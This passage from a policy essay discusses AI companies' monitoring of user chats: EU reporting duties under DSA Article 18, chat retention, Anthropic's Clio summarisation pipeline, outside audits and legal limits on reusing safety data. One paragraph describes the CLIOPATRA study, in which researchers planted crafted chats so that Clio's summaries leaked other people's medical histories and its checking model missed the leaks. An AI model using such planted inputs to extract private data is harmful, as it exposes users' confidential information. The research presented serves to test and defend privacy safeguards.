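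Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) is more doubtful that the DSA covers chatbots, because the DSA regulates intermediaries, which carry or store other people's material, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. That is a good argument about the answers, but it is weaker for Article 18, because a threat normally appears in what the user wrote. A saved chat history also looks much like storage at the user's request. A temporary chat is a harder case, because the user has asked the company not to save it.

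The European Commission hasn't settled the question. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026), this made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot to fall under the DSA. The law doesn't make clear whether search engines are hosting services, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that the status of the ordinary chat function remains open. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT separately from ChatGPT search among the services it covers, but doesn't mention Article 18.

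Even companies that are plainly hosting services lack clear guidance. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) describes a seven-week consultation on how the duty works and which crimes it covers. Until these questions are answered, a careful AI company should assume that Article 18 applies to saved chats in the EU.

If Article 18 applies, it could change some outcomes. Kaun describes a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three classmates in May 2025 after planning the attack in a long conversation with ChatGPT. If OpenAI's reviewers had read that conversation beforehand, Article 18 would probably have required them to report it. The duty to provide all relevant information would also cover a chatbot's replies, which OpenAI left out in the Brazilian case. But Article 18 doesn't require companies to publish their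 mistakes or tell the user.

Canada has no such law. Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that companies shouldn't set their own reporting standards when public safety is at risk, and compares them with banks and health professionals, which have legal duties to report. The comparison with banks also suggests a danger of over-reporting, since banks in the United States, which can face a penalty for missing a suspicious transaction, file millions of reports a year.

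### Keeping less, and hiding who wrote it

Keeping chats for less time would limit legal demands more than most other safeguards would. But a court can suspend deletion, as in the New York Times case. Deleting chats also destroys evidence that users or victims may need, such as the Tumbler Ridge logs.

Companies need to keep some chat history to detect repeated attempts to get round a filter. They need less to recognise someone they have already banned, because they can use payment details and technical traces instead of what the person wrote. They should also delete a classifier's score no later than the chat it describes, so that somebody can always check whether the score was fair.

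Another approach is to study conversations without learning who wrote them. Anthropic's *Clio* does this in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes short descriptions of chosen features, such as the topic. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups them with a method called k-means. The software picks a set number of centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
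3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the descriptions and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. Another model then checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a broad topic such as writing contains narrower ones.
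5. Staff explore the result on a map.

Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to include details that would identify a 15-person business. In its own test on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final groups of conversations. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, so cost does not justify having people read chats when a summary would be enough.

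People seem to care about this distinction. In the interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), five participants found it more acceptable for a company to reuse their conversations if the company didn't link the conversations to their identity and the reuse served a collective purpose.

Clio's privacy protections don't currently limit enforcement, because Anthropic removes them in safety investigations. But finding a pattern and identifying the people behind it can be separate steps, as they are in Clio's design. In the distillation cases, staff could have found a group of near-identical prompts, then asked someone independent for permission to see the accounts. Police referrals can't stay anonymous, but a company could have reviewers judge a threat before they see the user's name.

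The protections can also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on a mix of invented medical chats and real public ones. They planted chats designed to make it reveal another person's details. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases and were almost never wrong. The model that did the final check missed major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats when the collection was large, and they did not try it on Anthropic's live system. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described possible fixes, including better filtering and tighter access.

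Differential privacy would give a firmer guarantee. It adds randomness so that any result is almost equally likely with or without one person's chat:

probability with the chat ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The inequality also holds with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, including a person's chat can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so the result reveals very little about that person. Anthropic found this hard to apply to written summaries, though Annamalai and colleagues mention one system, Urania, that offers formal guarantees.

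### Outside audit

An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules. Nobody could review every automated check the way the SWIFT overseers reviewed every search, but an auditor could review the few decisions that matter most to individuals. For example, one person spending an hour on each could read all of OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals from a quarter in about five weeks.

Finding the threats that reviewers missed takes much more work. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen flags that reviewers dismissed and finds no real threats. If one dismissed flag in 1,000 were a real threat, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The auditor could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. But if reviewers had dismissed 1.2 million flags in total, those flags could still include up to 1,200 real threats.

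An auditor could also have checked Anthropic's estimate that the hidden Fable 5 restriction would affect little traffic, and examined the evidence behind its accusations against Chinese companies. The accused companies might not trust an auditor that Anthropic paid, but governments and cloud providers would not have had to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

The main weakness of outside audits is that a company can choose what the auditor examines. In August 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with Clio, and it commissioned an outside privacy audit. The auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider whether an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knew, could plant conversations and then read the published summaries. Opening Clio to outsiders had made that kind of attack more plausible.

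EU law will soon take part of this choice away from OpenAI. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to September 2026, over four times the threshold for the strictest rules. From January 2027, those rules will require OpenAI to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. They clearly cover the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the company may also have to assess the chat function as a related system, but that is not certain. The audits will test compliance with the DSA, which is different from checking whether OpenAI used safety records for other purposes.

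Outsiders could be involved before a company decides whether to report a user, as well as afterward. Giansante mentions reported talks between OpenAI and Canada's government about letting Canadian experts assess flagged chats and decide whether to notify the police. That would give a stranger's safety more weight than a company's reputation. But if the government chose the experts, it would in effect see private conversations before anyone had decided that it should. Independent clinicians with a duty of confidentiality would be a better choice.

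### A legal bar on other uses

All these safeguards are stronger if breaking them is illegal. In the United States, the law mostly punishes companies for breaking their promises. In 2022 Twitter paid a $150 million penalty after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of collecting phone numbers and email addresses for account security and then using them to target advertisements. An AI company that reused safety data after promising not to could face a similar case, though a company that had promised very little would face less legal risk.

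The two best-known sets of rules for advanced AI don't fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not limit what they may do with users' chats. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a company that lied about the purpose of a weapons classifier, but not to one that openly used the classifier for a second purpose.

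The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most capable models to keep monitoring them after release, but it sets no general rule on using the results for other purposes. According to Verfassungsblog, the AI Act's duties for such models apply to the model itself, before a company builds it into a product such as a chatbot. Limits on reuse in Europe therefore come mainly from the GDPR. SB 53 and the code both give companies more reason to monitor, but neither specifies where the monitoring should stop.

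India's data protection law is stricter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the law lists the only situations in which an organisation may use personal data without consent. A company can't add a purpose by arguing that its interests outweigh the user's. If customers' original consent didn't cover training an AI system on their data, the company has to ask again, make the data anonymous or drop the plan. It is unclear how far the law allows closely related uses of data that people volunteered.

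A similar list for safety monitoring could allow its use to prevent serious physical harm, major cyberattacks and fraud, and require a separate decision for any other use. Anthropic could still ban distillers for fraud, but it couldn't search stored safety records for people building a competing model. The list would need regular updates, because legislators writing it in 2024 would probably have missed some of the misuses that companies found in 2026.

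Police use of referred chats needs limits too. US law already bars prosecutors from using a patient's drug treatment records against that patient without consent or a court order. Cheon and colleagues would apply the same idea to referred chats. Officers could act on a warning at once, but prosecutors would need a judge's approval to use the conversation to punish the user for writing it. If the police found a bomb, they could use the chat as evidence about the bomb under the ordinary rules. In Florida, the deputies could still have gone to the woman's home, but a judge would have considered whether her messages to a chatbot should lead to a criminal charge.

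A broader bar that kept safety records out of every court would mainly protect the companies. OpenAI could have used it to withhold the Tumbler Ridge logs from the victims' families. The law should therefore let people who say a company harmed them obtain the records relevant to their claim, with other users' details removed.
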